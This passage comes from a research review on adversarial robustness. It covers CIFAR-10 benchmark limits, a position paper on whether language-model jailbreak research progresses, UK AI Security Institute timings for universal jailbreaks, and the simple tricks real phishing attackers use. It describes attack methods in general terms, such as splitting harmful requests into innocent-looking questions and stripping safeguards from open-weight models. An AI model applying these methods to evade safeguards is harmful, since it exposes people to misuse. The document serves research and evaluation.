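With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise 70% to 71.6%. Carbon emissions would increase roughly ninefold. The study used only a million synthetic pictures, so the formula may underestimate how much more computation would help with much more data.

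Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 100 million synthetic pictures for their own formula. For perfectly realistic pictures, it has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the error that training minimises, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same. The researchers estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The 2024 record took a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate extrapolates across a factor of almost a billion in computation, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that better methods are needed.

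Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark itself. RobustBench assumes that changes of up to 8/255 leave the correct label unchanged. To check this, three members of Bartoldson's team, along with GPT-4, tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the record classifier. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In some of these, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition, and in others it had produced a convincing picture of something else.

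Assuming people would correctly label every picture that the classifier got right, they would average 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. A perfect score is therefore probably out of reach, and a classifier that reached 90% would be about as good as a person. Without the invalid pictures, the classifier's score rises to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points with or without the invalid pictures, so they do not explain why classifiers are worse than people.

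Three people from the research team are a very small sample. But if the result holds up, the benchmark becomes less reliable as classifiers improve. An attacker can fool a weak classifier with changes that people barely notice, but may have to change what the picture appears to show to fool a strong one.

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) also consider the limit too generous. They found that even simple programs could detect almost all of AutoAttack's images, and that other attacks succeeded about as often while being much harder to detect. They argue that results on small CIFAR-10 images do not carry over well to larger ones. The detection result is weaker evidence than it looks, since adaptive attacks often get past detectors. The objection about image size matters more to anyone who wants to use these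 defences in a product.

### The case that language model research is not progressing

CIFAR-10 at least has a fixed limit and a clear score. Rando and colleagues argue in their position paper for the ICML 2026 conference that research on language models has neither, and that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. Some of the critics build such benchmarks themselves, including Florian Tramèr, who worked on both JailbreakBench and AgentDojo.

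They say that the problems have become harder to define. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for a picture of a cat because the picture should still show a cat after the attack. Jailbreaks have no similar limit, since instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed to get them. It is also less clear what counts as a successful attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful text and it does, the output is harmful, but the user has not discovered a weakness. "Unlearning" used to mean removing the influence of one training example, which researchers know how to do exactly. Now it can mean removing everything a model knows about biological weapons while keeping its knowledge of virology.

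The problems are also harder to solve. An attack on a picture can follow the gradient through small changes to each pixel. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, so automated searches work much less well, and the strongest jailbreaks often come from people. Defenders therefore lack a strong automatic attack to train against. They also cannot prove that a model resists every allowed change if nobody can say which changes are allowed. When the weights are public, an attacker can retrain the model as well as change its input, and has to search over far more values.

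Finally, results are harder to evaluate because judges make mistakes, usefulness has no single measure and companies change their models without notice.

Some of this now looks too pessimistic. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated search did about as well as a skilled individual, and coding agents have since written attack algorithms that beat the best published ones. AgentDojo avoids most arguments about harm by checking what an agent did. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are more rigorous, but note that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the environments are simulated.

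They discuss four opposing views. One is that the work is harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. This is compatible with their argument. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or advance scientific understanding. For the second aim, they want narrow problems with formal definitions, such as the pixel limit.

Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot never needs to explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier must recognise real cats. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They also doubt defences that look for signs of harmful behaviour inside the model, because similar detectors for images failed against later attacks.

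Others argue that several layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but warn that secret, complicated systems are hard for outsiders to test. A company may then mistake a lack of published attacks for security.

The last view is that progress is already happening, since newer models are harder to attack. The reply is that models may resist typical attacks better but have barely improved against the worst ones, as most still give harmful answers under attack. Under this very high standard, a safeguard that only makes attacks harder has no value. That standard makes sense where one successful attack could be catastrophic and the attacker has plenty of resources, but not for most other misuse.

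### The time needed to break a model

In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, presented some evidence on cost. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker could reuse throughout a harmful project that needs many answers from the model.

The team broke every model it tested, but the time needed rose about fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This compares only two models, released six months apart. The team broke the first with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes do not include the time someone had spent discovering that attack, and the effort of finding a new jailbreak may have risen much less. On the other hand, Davies, who called time a "pretty rough metric", said that his team's methods had become more sophisticated over two years, which would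 make later models look weaker than they are.

The improvement was also uneven. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He saw much less progress for models with public weights, because attackers can remove the safeguards.

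The notes for Adam Gleave's podcast interview give a more recent estimate, that an expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. This supports the same conclusion, but it comes from a different group, so it does not extend the institute's series. FAR.AI also found that some rival products were still easy to break.

These results count against the claim that nothing has improved, but they are weak evidence that public benchmarks helped, because this kind of progress could happen without a public ranking. Davies credits targeted investment by companies, such as in separate programs that flag harmful conversations. His team also reports attacks privately to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and works with them on fixes.

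### What real attackers do

Research can make progress on a benchmark without making products safer if real attackers use methods the benchmark doesn't test. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that this was happening in machine learning security. Their evidence predates the widespread use of chatbots.

One study examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool it. The attackers used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). Some pages left out the name or logo.

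Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't be certain that none of these attackers used gradients. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss a sophisticated attack that led the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and often work, but not that sophisticated attacks are rare.

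Real products also have defences that a test of a single model leaves out. At Facebook, someone posting spam has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before reaching the content classifier. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which check stopped them. An attack that needs thousands of queries might work on the classifier in a laboratory but never get past the first check.

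Query counts can also be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them, four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see what their rivals did. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. If a benchmark counted only queries, the slower attack would appear to take less effort.

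Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images, while 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% ran experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs.

Newer benchmarks for chatbots address part of the objection. JailbreakBench and FAR.AI used attacks that were circulating online, and AgentDojo tests an agent with its tools instead of a model alone. But most tests still leave out account checks and monitoring, which come first at Facebook. The main CIFAR-10 ranking still uses the same pixel limit.

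A test that assumes stronger attackers than today's can still be useful, because a simple tool may later make a difficult attack easy for anyone to carry out. But a company should not rely on such a test alone when deciding where to spend its security budget.

### Evidence without a comparison group

All of this evidence is observational and has no comparison group, so it does not show what would have happened without shared benchmarks.

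The CIFAR-10 record shows why it is hard to tell whether shared benchmarks have advanced research. The best score had already reached 65.87% when RobustBench appeared in October 2020, so about 22 of the 30 points were gained before the ranking existed. Progress then slowed, but it might have done so without the ranking, since the easiest improvements usually come first. Researchers had also been sharing the CIFAR-10 pictures and testing one another's defences for years before RobustBench.

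There are clear signs that researchers built on each other's work, as Donoho would predict. Bartoldson and colleagues started from the training recipe of a leading RobustBench entry, and Wu and colleagues reused synthetic images from the team behind that entry. Both groups might have found this work through the published paper and code, even without a ranking. Debenedetti and colleagues report that some of the best techniques were difficult to reproduce exactly, so sharing did not always make it easy to build on earlier work.

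Donoho's comparison between fields has a similar problem. Contests are easier to organise in fields where success is easy to measure, and those fields might progress faster even without contests. He notes that companies also spent billions on deep learning, which makes it hard to separate the effects of contests and money.

There is stronger evidence that shared tests help researchers reject false claims. AutoAttack lowered the published scores of dozens of defences, and further attacks on downloadable classifiers erased the apparent gains of MeanSparse. In each case, anyone with the code can check the attack that changed the score. But researchers did not always need a ranking. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not listed on RobustBench, and outside researchers still showed that its score was far too high.
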